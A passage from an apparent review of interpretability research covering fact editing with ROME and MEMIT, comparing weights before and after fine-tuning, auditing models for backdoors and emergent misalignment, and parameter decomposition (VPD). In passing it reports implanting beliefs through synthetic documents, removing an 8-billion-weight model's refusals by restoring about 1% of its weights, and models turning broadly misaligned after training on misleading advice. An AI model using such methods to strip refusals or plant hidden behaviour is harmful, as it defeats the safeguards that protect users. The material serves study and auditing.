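The edits have other limits. They work in one direction, so a model that has learned a new answer to "The Space Needle is" needs a separate edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The edited model also generates made-up details that fit the change. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Fifteen volunteers found text from models edited with ROME more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than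 text from models trained with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

ROME inserts a single fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert many at once and spreads the change over several layers. Neither suits a belief with many parts, such as a whole invented episode in history. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares a newer editor, AlphaEdit, with synthetic document fine-tuning. That method generates a varied collection of papers, news articles and textbooks that support the new claim, then trains the model on them without first finding where the old belief is stored. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the method sometimes implants genuine beliefs. Without precautions such as a tag at the start of each training document, the model brings up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

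### Testing location against edit success

Meng and colleagues had found that the layers that scored highest in tracing, averaged over many facts, were roughly the layers where edits worked best on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, a fact that traces strongly to layer 17 should be easier to edit there than a fact that doesn't.

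They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already completed correctly. Many of these traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. For each fact, they edited nine different layers in turn and recorded two numbers for each layer:

rewrite score = [P(false answer, after) − P(false answer, before)] / [1 − P(false answer, before)]

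tracing effect = [P(true answer, noise and restoration) − P(true answer, noise)] / [P(true answer, no noise) − P(true answer, noise)]

For the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the MLP outputs around some layer raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect there would be 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted linear regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%, 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

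That first result is less damning than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for a fact's location to explain. A fairer test needs edits that sometimes fail, and a wider set of experiments came closer to providing one. These covered five editing problems, shown here for a prompt that places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain:

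| Editing problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the answer that the model gave under noise more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise added to the university's name | Make "Spain" more likely |

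Hase and colleagues tried each problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a cap on how far any weight could move. The choice of layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%.

The link was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3%. For the other problems it added at most about 1.5%, even for erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to help most. The link was no stronger when the researchers edited all five layers restored during tracing, or when they analysed only facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with scores based on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations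 instead of restoring them.

### Why an edit in the wrong place can work

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing a layer that doesn't normally store a fact can still override that fact. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add three units towards "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add eight units towards "Paris". The model will answer "Paris" by a margin of five units, even though the layers that store the old fact still work as before.

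This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, but it is still a hypothesis. Later layers depend on particular inputs from earlier ones, so they might not be able to use information that arrives at an unusual point. On this question, Meng and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite one that arbitrary swaps do great damage. A more recent study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap supports the override account in one respect, since it found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

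Measurement error could also hide a real link between where a fact is stored and how well editing there works. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings of the Space Needle's location gave layers 18 and 14. If the traced layer varies this much with wording, it would predict edit success poorly even if the true storage location mattered a great deal. This weakens any claim that storage location is irrelevant, but it doesn't justify using tracing to choose a layer, and it can't explain why ROME worked at almost every layer tested.

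A more basic explanation is that tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the network, not which weights put it there. An editor needs to know which weights can be changed to give a different answer without harming much else. Fact forcing supports this explanation somewhat, because it uses the same noisy input as tracing and is the problem where tracing and editing agreed best, though still weakly.

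Because an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, a successful edit does not show that the edited weights stored the old fact, or that the old fact is gone. Whether it is gone matters much more for hazardous knowledge than for the Space Needle's location. Overriding also makes a fact hard to protect. If layers 16 to 20 were frozen to preserve "Seattle", layer 6 could still learn "Paris", which is the same problem as with neuron 9.

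### Facts spread over many neurons

A search over neurons might locate a fact more precisely than a search over layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this in Anthropic's Fellows Program and reported the work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier studies had mostly described neurons by the inputs that activate them. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate each neuron's contribution into words the model might produce. They then switched neurons off to see when the model would get a fact wrong.

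For 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The search may not have found the smallest set. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as more neurons were changed. Even 273 neurons would be only 0.06% of the MLP neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

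The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. It had lost the author but apparently kept clues about his region and profession. A tester who checked only whether "García Márquez" had disappeared would record a clean removal, although the model now gives a false answer. 新智元 relays the researchers' suggestion that some of the false statements models make unprompted may arise in the same way.

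These results fit fairly well with ROME's success. ROME edits one matrix, but in GPT-2 XL that matrix has about ten million weights, and a rank-one update normally changes nearly all of them slightly, so its success doesn't show that a fact is stored in a few weights. Shone and Dunlap add that the many neurons behind a fact are readable, so a person could inspect the list before an edit and see which related concepts it might disturb.

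Searches can be much better at finding which weights to remove to destroy a fact than at finding where to write a new one. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, located weights without running the model. They searched the MLPs for weight vectors similar to the model's vector for the word "CEO", then set the closest ones to zero. In OPT-6.7B, zeroing 2% of the units in the MLPs' first matrices cut the score on naming companies' chief executives to 7 out of 100, while the score on national capitals stayed at 100. Zeroing the same number of random units left the chief executives score at 87. The targeted cut was less specific in GPT-NeoX-20B, where the capitals score fell to 71. These cuts may work partly by stopping the model from processing the word "CEO" in the question, in which case the names could still be in the weights.

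### Locating and editing in 2026

Recent work mostly agrees with Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reviews follow-up studies of other models, in which the choice of layer again predicted edit success better than tracing scores did. It finds that one fixed layer is close to the best choice on average, and proposes finding that layer from the gradients for the old and new answers. This would simplify automation, because an engineer could choose one layer for a whole model instead of searching for each fact.

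The clearest apparent exception comes from masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing scores with the success of edits across groups of layers. The correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits also worked well in layers with low tracing scores. Tracing, gradients and switching MLPs off agreed closely in both models, so the choice of locating method doesn't explain the difference. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it shows that tracing scores and edit success follow the same pattern across layers, the kind of agreement that Meng and colleagues found, and doesn't measure whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit it.

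Choosing layers separately for each input has brought modest gains at best. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. On a fine-grained test of whether edits generalise, always editing the last three layers scored 70.9, editing layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0, and a fast method that picks layers for each input scored 76.3. But on the ordinary test of generalisation, the fast method scored lowest, with 91.1 against 93.3 for tracing. Avoiding the last layers seems to matter more than finding the exact layer for each fact.

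Developers of editing methods still choose layers in several ways. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the fact, along with its two neighbours. *Moir* (2026) averages causal traces over 100 prompts and edits the block of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. It constrains its edits because, it says, the MLP weights in these layers do not store facts in isolation.

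Averaged tracing is a reasonable way to find a promising region, but a better way to choose among layers is to try edits in several and measure the results, including the damage to similar facts. Nearly all of this evidence concerns statements that pair a subject with an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) observes that editing research favours such statements because they are the easiest to test, which leaves open whether other kinds of learning follow the same pattern.

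## Instruction following and refusal: comparing weights before and after training

Researchers looking for where a finished model stores "Seattle" usually have no version of the model that differs only in lacking that fact. Following instructions and refusing harmful requests are easier to isolate, because models mostly learn these behaviours late in training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to get an instruction-tuned model. If they save both checkpoints, a researcher can subtract one set of weights from the other.

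Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that programmers use, which can list the 50 lines that changed in a million lines of code so that nobody has to reread them all to approve an update. The same idea works for two checkpoints because they share an architecture. If they respond differently to the same prompt under the same settings, the cause must be in the weights that differ. This may not narrow the search much, since fine-tuning can slightly change nearly every weight. Most of those changes may have nothing to do with the behaviour, so researchers still need a way to rank them.

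### Producing a signal and passing it on

Comparing two checkpoints also helps with the problem from the first section that a component can look important only because it passes on what other weights produced. Suppose that when a prompt asks for an answer in capital letters, neuron A in layer 2 outputs 0 in the base model and 1 after fine-tuning. Head B in layer 15 copies A's output to the position where the model writes its answer, and fine-tuning left B's weights unchanged.

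Swapping A's weights from the tuned model into the base model restores the whole signal, while swapping in B's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models. Patching in B's activation from the tuned model also raises the signal from 0 to 1, which makes B look decisive. An engineer who trusted that activation test and froze B would leave A free to change in later training.

### Transplanting one component at a time

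*Weight Patching* (Sun and colleagues, April 2026) turned this swap into a search. It used pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. The six tasks were instructions that a program can check, such as answering in capitals, using no commas or including a title.

The probability of a single next word is a poor score for such tasks, because the model has to keep following the instruction throughout its answer. Sun and colleagues therefore measured an internal signal:

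1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. At each layer, the average difference between the residual streams at one position gives a direction, v.
2. Add each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream, and keep the layer where this best makes the base model follow the instruction.
3. Let F be the similarity between the residual stream at that layer and v.

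The effect of a component c is the share of the missing signal that returns when the base model gets c's trained weights:

effect(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the transplant, the effect is (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 0.1. For a neuron, the transplant includes the weights that determine when it activates and those that determine what it adds to the residual stream. For an attention head, it includes only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the key and value weights.

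For the other instructions in the test set, the directions were too weak to use. The results therefore apply only to instructions that leave a clear signal at one layer, which are probably the easiest to locate.

### Shallow, middle and late layers

On the capital-letters task, patching activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, as in the example of head B. Patching weights picked out neurons in the shallow layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Sun and colleagues then switched the selected components off in one test and restored them in the base model in another:

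| Components | Effect of switching them off | Effect of restoring them in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow neurons, ranked by weights | Sudden collapse once enough are off | Substantial recovery |
| Middle-layer heads, ranked by activations | Sharp fall after only a few | Limited recovery |
| Late neurons | Rapid but more gradual fall | Substantial recovery |

They propose that shallow neurons supply the signal, middle heads collect and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. The heads do seem to take in information from the instruction, since they attend much more to its words in the tuned model than in the base model.

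As a further check, Sun and colleagues traced which neurons fed the 20 most important heads. On average, about 35% of these neurons were also on the list from weight patching, far more than chance would give. But some overlap is expected because both methods multiply the same weight changes by slopes from the same signal, so the switching-off and restoring tests are better evidence.

The neurons were also fairly specific to each instruction. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 shallow neurons for one instruction, the recovery was usually strongest on that instruction and weaker on the other five. So a model seems to follow different instructions in a similar way but with partly different neurons. Freezing the neurons for "no commas" would probably only partly protect the model's ability to follow "answer in capitals".

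The sudden collapse suggests that weight patching, like the one-at-a-time searches on the benchmark, can miss components that work only as a group. If the signal appears only when at least three of four neurons have their trained weights, transplanting any one of them alone doesn't restore it, so all four score 0.

### A faster estimate

An exact search needs a separate transplant for every neuron. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a first-order estimate, which works like input-times-gradient but uses the change in each weight instead of the change in an activation:

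estimate(c) = average over prompts of [sum over c's weights of (trained value − base value) × (slope of F with respect to that weight, in the base model)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

The table compares the estimate with the exact search, averaged over the six tasks, on three consumer graphics cards:

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Exact search over neurons | Estimate for neurons |
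|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B would share only about two, so a 53% overlap is a strong result for a five-second calculation. But the estimate still misses nearly half of the neurons that the exact search ranks highest, and agreement was lowest in the largest model. One likely cause is that input-times-gradient relies on the slope at one point, which can be 0 even where the full change has a large effect. Sun and colleagues recommend using the estimate to make a shortlist. It is good enough for that, but not for choosing what to freeze without further tests.

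### A test by merging models

If the scores identify the weights behind an ability, they should help combine models. Sun and colleagues used three experts fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, one each for instruction following, mathematics and code. Each component of the merged model combines the experts' weight changes in proportion to their scores for that component. For example, when merging only the instruction and code experts, if they score 0.06 and 0.02 for a component, it gets 75% of the instruction expert's change and 25% of the code expert's.

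The method beat six others on average over six tests in three of the four combinations. The last two columns below leave out the one test of instruction following:

| Experts merged | Component scores | Best other method | Component scores, other five tests | Same rival, other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code, mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
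| Instructions, mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

All of the method's lead comes from instruction following, and the method is slightly behind on everything else. This suggests that the scores locate something useful for following instructions, but it's not much evidence that they would work as well for mathematics or code. The merged code and instruction model scored 54.0 on instruction following, while the instruction expert scored only 35.5 by itself, which is hard to explain if merging only kept the right weights.

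### Rewarding a mixture of two checkpoints

Weight patching depends on finding a clear internal direction. Arora and colleagues avoid this by adapting Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning a ranking of components, to score weight changes by what the model writes. Where the original version blends activations from two inputs, this one blends weights from two checkpoints:

mixed weight = first value + mask × (second value − first value)

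A weight of 2 in the first checkpoint and 6 in the second becomes 3 when its mask value is 0.25.

Open-ended behaviour such as politeness has no known right answer, unlike the benchmark tasks, so Arora and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way of scoring finished answers. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge, which can be another model, scores them. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the method adjusts the ranking to make the first two, which are above the average of 0.5, more likely and the last two less likely. If all four get the same score, the method skips the prompt because it gives no information. The method repeats this with many different budgets, so it still produces a single ranking of the weight changes.

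With this approach, restoring about 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights to their base values removed its refusals with little loss of ability.

Arora and colleagues also tested the basic method on a small artificial network whose important connections they knew. The network squeezes 128 inputs through 16 numbers, so superposition creates many accidental connections. A gradient method was best at identifying the known connections, but Matryoshka Attribution's ranking produced the best-performing trimmed network, which outperformed the full one. A ranking that works very well for keeping or removing a behaviour therefore may not be the most accurate at identifying the weights intended to produce it.

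### Behaviour that spreads beyond its training data

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as misleading medical advice, also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Arora and colleagues tested whether the narrow behaviour and its wider effects depend on the same weight changes.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models on misleading medical or financial advice and on several harmless tasks with the same structure. In one harmless task, the model learned to answer French prompts in German and was tested on whether it also answered English prompts in German. Others used capital letters, pirate speech or British spelling. Each model trained on 7,200 examples. The researchers then used Matryoshka Attribution, this time without a reward score, to rank the weight changes by how much they helped on the training data, and added the top-ranked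 changes back to the original model.

The top 0.1% of the weight changes recovered nearly all the improvement on new examples of the training task, but less of the improvement on the training examples themselves, so the remaining changes seem to include a good deal of memorisation. Less than 1% of the changes was enough to restore the trained behaviour, but the wider effects usually needed more. In some cases, a subset of under 0.1% kept the trained behaviour and removed nearly all of the wider effects.

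Developers would find it very useful to keep specialised training without its side effects, but this didn't work in every case. In Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice and wider misalignment returned together as more of the weight changes were restored. The capital-letters task showed a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

Even in the successful cases, the wider effects may depend on different weights, or they may depend on the same weights and need a stronger push. If answering French prompts in German takes a push of 1 and answering English prompts in German takes a push of 3, any small subset with a push of 2 will produce the first behaviour without the second. Shrinking the whole weight change until it also gives a push of 2 would help to tell these explanations apart. If the wider effects disappeared then too, there would be little reason to think that they depend on different weights.

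### Searching for a behaviour nobody has described

The searches above all start with a known behaviour, but an auditor may have only a fine-tuned model, its base version and a suspicion that something is wrong. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a search for such cases, which needs no training data. The search breaks the difference between the two models' weight matrices into simple directions and examines the largest. These correlate strongly with newly trained behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

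Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons instead. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so an auditor can examine both the inputs that activate the neuron and the vector it adds. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly, an automatic description of those passages, and the words that its vector makes more likely. Either an agent running Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search then used this information to choose the relevant neurons.

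Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The test models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The researchers found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that use the weights to find such behaviours. They conclude that the neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned during the original training.

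Test models of this kind may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training changes a model's activations even on the first few words of random text. Adding this change back into the activations produces text that resembles the training data. An AI agent that could see the change identified the subject of the training much better than one that could only question the model. But the paper says these traces are probably due to overfitting, and finds that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes them. Success on a deliberately simple backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a behaviour that emerges from months of varied training.

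### Does a small change show where a behaviour is stored?

These results don't show that following instructions is stored in a few thousand neurons, or refusal in 1% of the weights. The weights that training changes may only control when a model uses an ability stored in other weights. For example, a hypothetical base model might have 10,000 weights that hold pirate vocabulary and grammar, but use them only when a prompt asks for a pirate. If fine-tuning changed ten other weights and made the model talk like a pirate all the time, comparing the weights before and after would find only those ten.

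Transplanting the ten weights into the base model restores the whole behaviour, so they get a perfect score. But they contain no pirate vocabulary and would do nothing in a model without the other 10,000 weights. Unlike the sufficiency test in the first section, a weight transplant keeps the rest of the language model working. It therefore shows only that changing these weights is enough to produce the behaviour in that model, which is a much weaker claim than that the weights are enough on their own.

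Real fine-tuning seems to work at least partly like this. Sun and colleagues made the base model follow instructions better by adding a single direction, without changing its weights, so it must already have had much of what it needed to write in capitals or avoid commas. They also found that the weights that determine *when* a neuron activates were much more useful for locating the behaviour than those that determine *what* the neuron adds. This fits Shone and Dunlap's conclusion that fine-tuning reuses existing functions. But restoring the late neurons, which help turn the signal into text, also brought back much of the behaviour, so the base model did not have everything it needed, and training had changed some of those neurons too.

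Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* similarly proposes that the structure for refusal is already present in the base model and that alignment training connects it to behaviour. As evidence, it cites an intervention that changes the tuned model but has little effect on the base model. This shows that the targeted neurons don't yet control refusal in the base model, but it would also fit a base model with no such structure.

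The distinction affects both editing and freezing. Undoing the ten changes would stop the unprompted pirate talk, but the model would still talk like a pirate when asked. Freezing the ten weights would keep the built-in request for pirate speech, but later training on formal letters could overwrite the vocabulary it depends on. An engineer who wanted to preserve the behaviour would also have to protect the 10,000 weights. Comparing the two checkpoints would not reveal those weights, because they are the same in both.

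Even a small share of a large model's weights can be hard to inspect. One percent of an 8-billion-weight model is 80 million weights, about two-thirds as many as in all of GPT-2 Small. An automated search can list them, but a person could not check the list by reading it. The section on safety weights covers whether another search would return the same list.

### When there is no earlier version

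All of these methods need a checkpoint that lacks the behaviour, and the result depends on which one the researcher chooses. In the ten-neuron network from the first section, for example, a first stage of training might have produced neurons 1 and 2, which can refuse harmful requests by themselves, and a second stage the backup pair, 3 and 4. Comparing the final network with the original could find both pairs, but comparing it with the network after the first stage could find neither, because both versions refuse all hundred harmful requests. If F measured refusals, the denominator in the weight-patching formula would then be zero.

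Abilities from the original training are harder still to isolate this way. An earlier checkpoint that lacks a piece of chemistry will usually also lack much grammar, history and arithmetic, so the difference between the checkpoints reflects all of these gaps. The 2022 proposal to freeze an agent's goals has a similar problem, because it would need a version of the agent with the same knowledge and skills but without those goals.

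Developers can make future comparisons easier by saving a checkpoint before each stage of fine-tuning. They could also train on one kind of behaviour at a time, so that each difference in weights reflects fewer behaviours. But if a model learns refusal and instruction following in the same stage, subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones can't separate the two, and the search again depends on inputs and a score that distinguish them.

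## A small language model split into thousands of parts

Parameter decomposition uses ordinary text to split the weights of a finished model into simple parts, without needing an earlier checkpoint or a score for the behaviour. Researchers then work out which parts the behaviour uses.

The approach also does not assume that the weights behind a behaviour line up with neurons, heads or layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, and those neurons may have other functions too. Even so, there could be one pattern of weight values across the whole network that the model needs only when the fact is relevant. Lucius Bushnaq had also worked on the 2022 proposal to freeze an agent's goals.

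### Many ways to split a matrix

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the kind that ROME adds to edit a fact. Researchers call such a part a subcomponent. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point along its read direction, then adds its write direction to the output, scaled by that amount.

There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Here are two for the matrix [2 0; 6 1]:

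| Split | Parts needed for the input (1, 0) | Parts needed for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| [2 0; 6 0] + [0 0; 0 1] | The first | The second |
| [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 6 1] | Both | The second |

The second split divides the matrix by row, as a search over output neurons would. The first split better describes what the matrix does with these inputs, because each input uses only one part. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the first across a whole network.

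### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues called their first method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It trains a set of parts that add up to the original weights, keeping each part simple and using as few as possible for any one input. For each input, it estimates every part's importance from gradients, keeps the k most important, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

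*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), published five months later, explained why the method was impractical for larger networks. Each part had as many weights as the whole network, so splitting a 28-million-weight model into ten thousand parts would take 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to guess k in advance, and the results were very sensitive to the guess. Finally, gradients could be a poor measure of importance, as they are for A and B in the network whose output is a + b, capped at 1.

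Their method, SPD, dealt with all three problems. Its parts are subcomponents of single matrices, so a part of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. SPD doesn't use k. Instead, it trains a small network to predict which subcomponents matter for each input, and tests the prediction by turning the others down by random amounts and checking that the output stays about the same. SPD worked on every toy network they tried, including two that APD had failed on.

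Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then tried SPD on GPT-2 Small with only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing a first-MLP subcomponent that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, but the model still named Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. The suppression worked in only one direction, as ROME's edits do.

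*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model, using a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The team had found that random ablations are too easy a test because they rarely hit the worst combination. A deliberate search could still find combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random, so VPD trains against an adversary that looks for them.

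### How VPD works

VPD trains its parts to have four properties:

- Parameter-faithful: The parts add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix makes up any difference, and a penalty keeps it small.
- Minimal: As few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: With the important parts on, the output stays the same whatever happens to the others.
- Simple: Each part does as little as possible. All parts have rank one, and an extra penalty encourages VPD to divide a part that does two unrelated jobs.

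A second neural network, the importance function, reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every word position. This sets how far a test may turn the subcomponent down:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is any number from 0 to 1, and the mask multiplies the subcomponent. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.25, the mask is at least 0.25. The leftover matrix always has an importance of 0, so the model must be able to work without it.

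Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text.
2. Get an importance for every subcomponent at every position.
3. Choose one set of r values at random, and let the adversary choose another by gradient ascent, to make the output as different from the original as it can.
4. Run the model with each set of masks and compare its next-word probabilities with the original ones. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.
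5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce this divergence and the penalties for high importance.

Mask learning, covered earlier, keeps the parts fixed and learns the masks themselves, whereas VPD learns the parts and a limit on the masks.

### Why parts must be removable in any combination

The third property is much stricter than requiring the important parts to work with everything else turned off. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it by describing a way to cheat on the easier test. Each text in the training data gets its own invented part, which gives the model's output on that text and is labelled important only there. One last part makes the total come out right. This decomposition gets perfect scores, but it is a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model.

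A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test detects the cheat. Its output is 3 times its input, and the training data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. The cheat has one part for each input, each with weight 3, and a balancing part with weight −3.

| Parts switched on | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 |
| The part for input 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The parts for inputs 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
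| The part for input 1 and the balancing part | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows look perfect. In the last two, parts that are supposedly unimportant for the input 1 change its output, so the decomposition fails the strict test. A faithful decomposition has one part with the weight 3, important for both inputs.

The same requirement lets an engineer combine results from different prompts. To protect a behaviour across a hundred prompts, the engineer would take every part that matters for at least one of them. In the lookup table, combining the parts for only two inputs doubles the output.

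### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights on part of The Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, but not the matrices that encode and decode words. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live at the end, meaning their average importance was above a tiny threshold. At a typical word position, 205 of them mattered.

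The number of live parts doesn't seem to depend on how many the researchers allow. In four runs that allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number of live ones, counted a different way, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The parts span multiple units of the kind that earlier searches relied on. In the attention layer the team studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent was spread across more than one head.

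The reconstruction is far from exact. With only the important parts on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The adversary can also still find harmful combinations. The divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of the parts labelled unimportant therefore matter a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary with enough freedom could combine many tiny accidental effects (the interference covered in a later section) and break even a good decomposition. They suggest that the parts need only withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. This standard is sensible for editing by hand but less reassuring for freezing, because further training is itself a search by gradient descent and could find combinations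 that no person would have tried.

### Closing a bracket

After the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues traced which subcomponents contribute most directly to this prediction. The top two are in the MLPs of the last two layers. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Other closing marks, such as ")", become more likely, so the model still seems to have the information that something needs closing, but not what.

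The team also looked for a set of subcomponents that could make the prediction. A lenient search, which only asks for the right answer with everything else off, found 14. A search with an adversary found 158. The 14 pass the lenient test but fail completely once an adversary can turn other parts back on. The right number of parts therefore depends on what an engineer wants to do:

| Aim | Subcomponents |
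|---|---|
| Nearly eliminate the prediction | 2 |
| Reproduce it with everything else off | 14 |
| Reproduce it while an adversary controls the rest | 158 |

In a second example, the model completes "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.586. With six subcomponents alone, the probability rises to 0.895, but with an adversary it falls below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation is that the six push towards "her" but do not suppress the parts that push towards other words.

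A check on the original model provides the best evidence that the lenient test misleads. Removing the bracket circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 from the original model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so these outputs matter. Removing them from the 158-part circuit leaves the probability at about 1 under the lenient test, which makes them look irrelevant. The probability falls to 0.021 under the adversarial test, close to the result in the original model.

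Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a large share of published circuits probably leave out parts that matter. Their two examples support this, although both come from one small model. An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Removing two parts is enough to stop the model closing angle brackets, but freezing that ability probably requires something closer to the full 158. Even those may not be enough, because the adversary can only turn existing parts up or down, whereas training can create new ones, like neuron 9 in the first section.

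### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If the parts are real, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon but mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere, such as a colon before a list. They kept one subcomponent's read direction but changed its write direction to point at the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model then completed emoticons as ":o".

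For comparison, the researchers trained adapters, small low-rank additions to the same matrix. Training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" and penalised them for changing anything else. The researchers measured off-target effects on the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) on either side of an emoticon, and on text in general.

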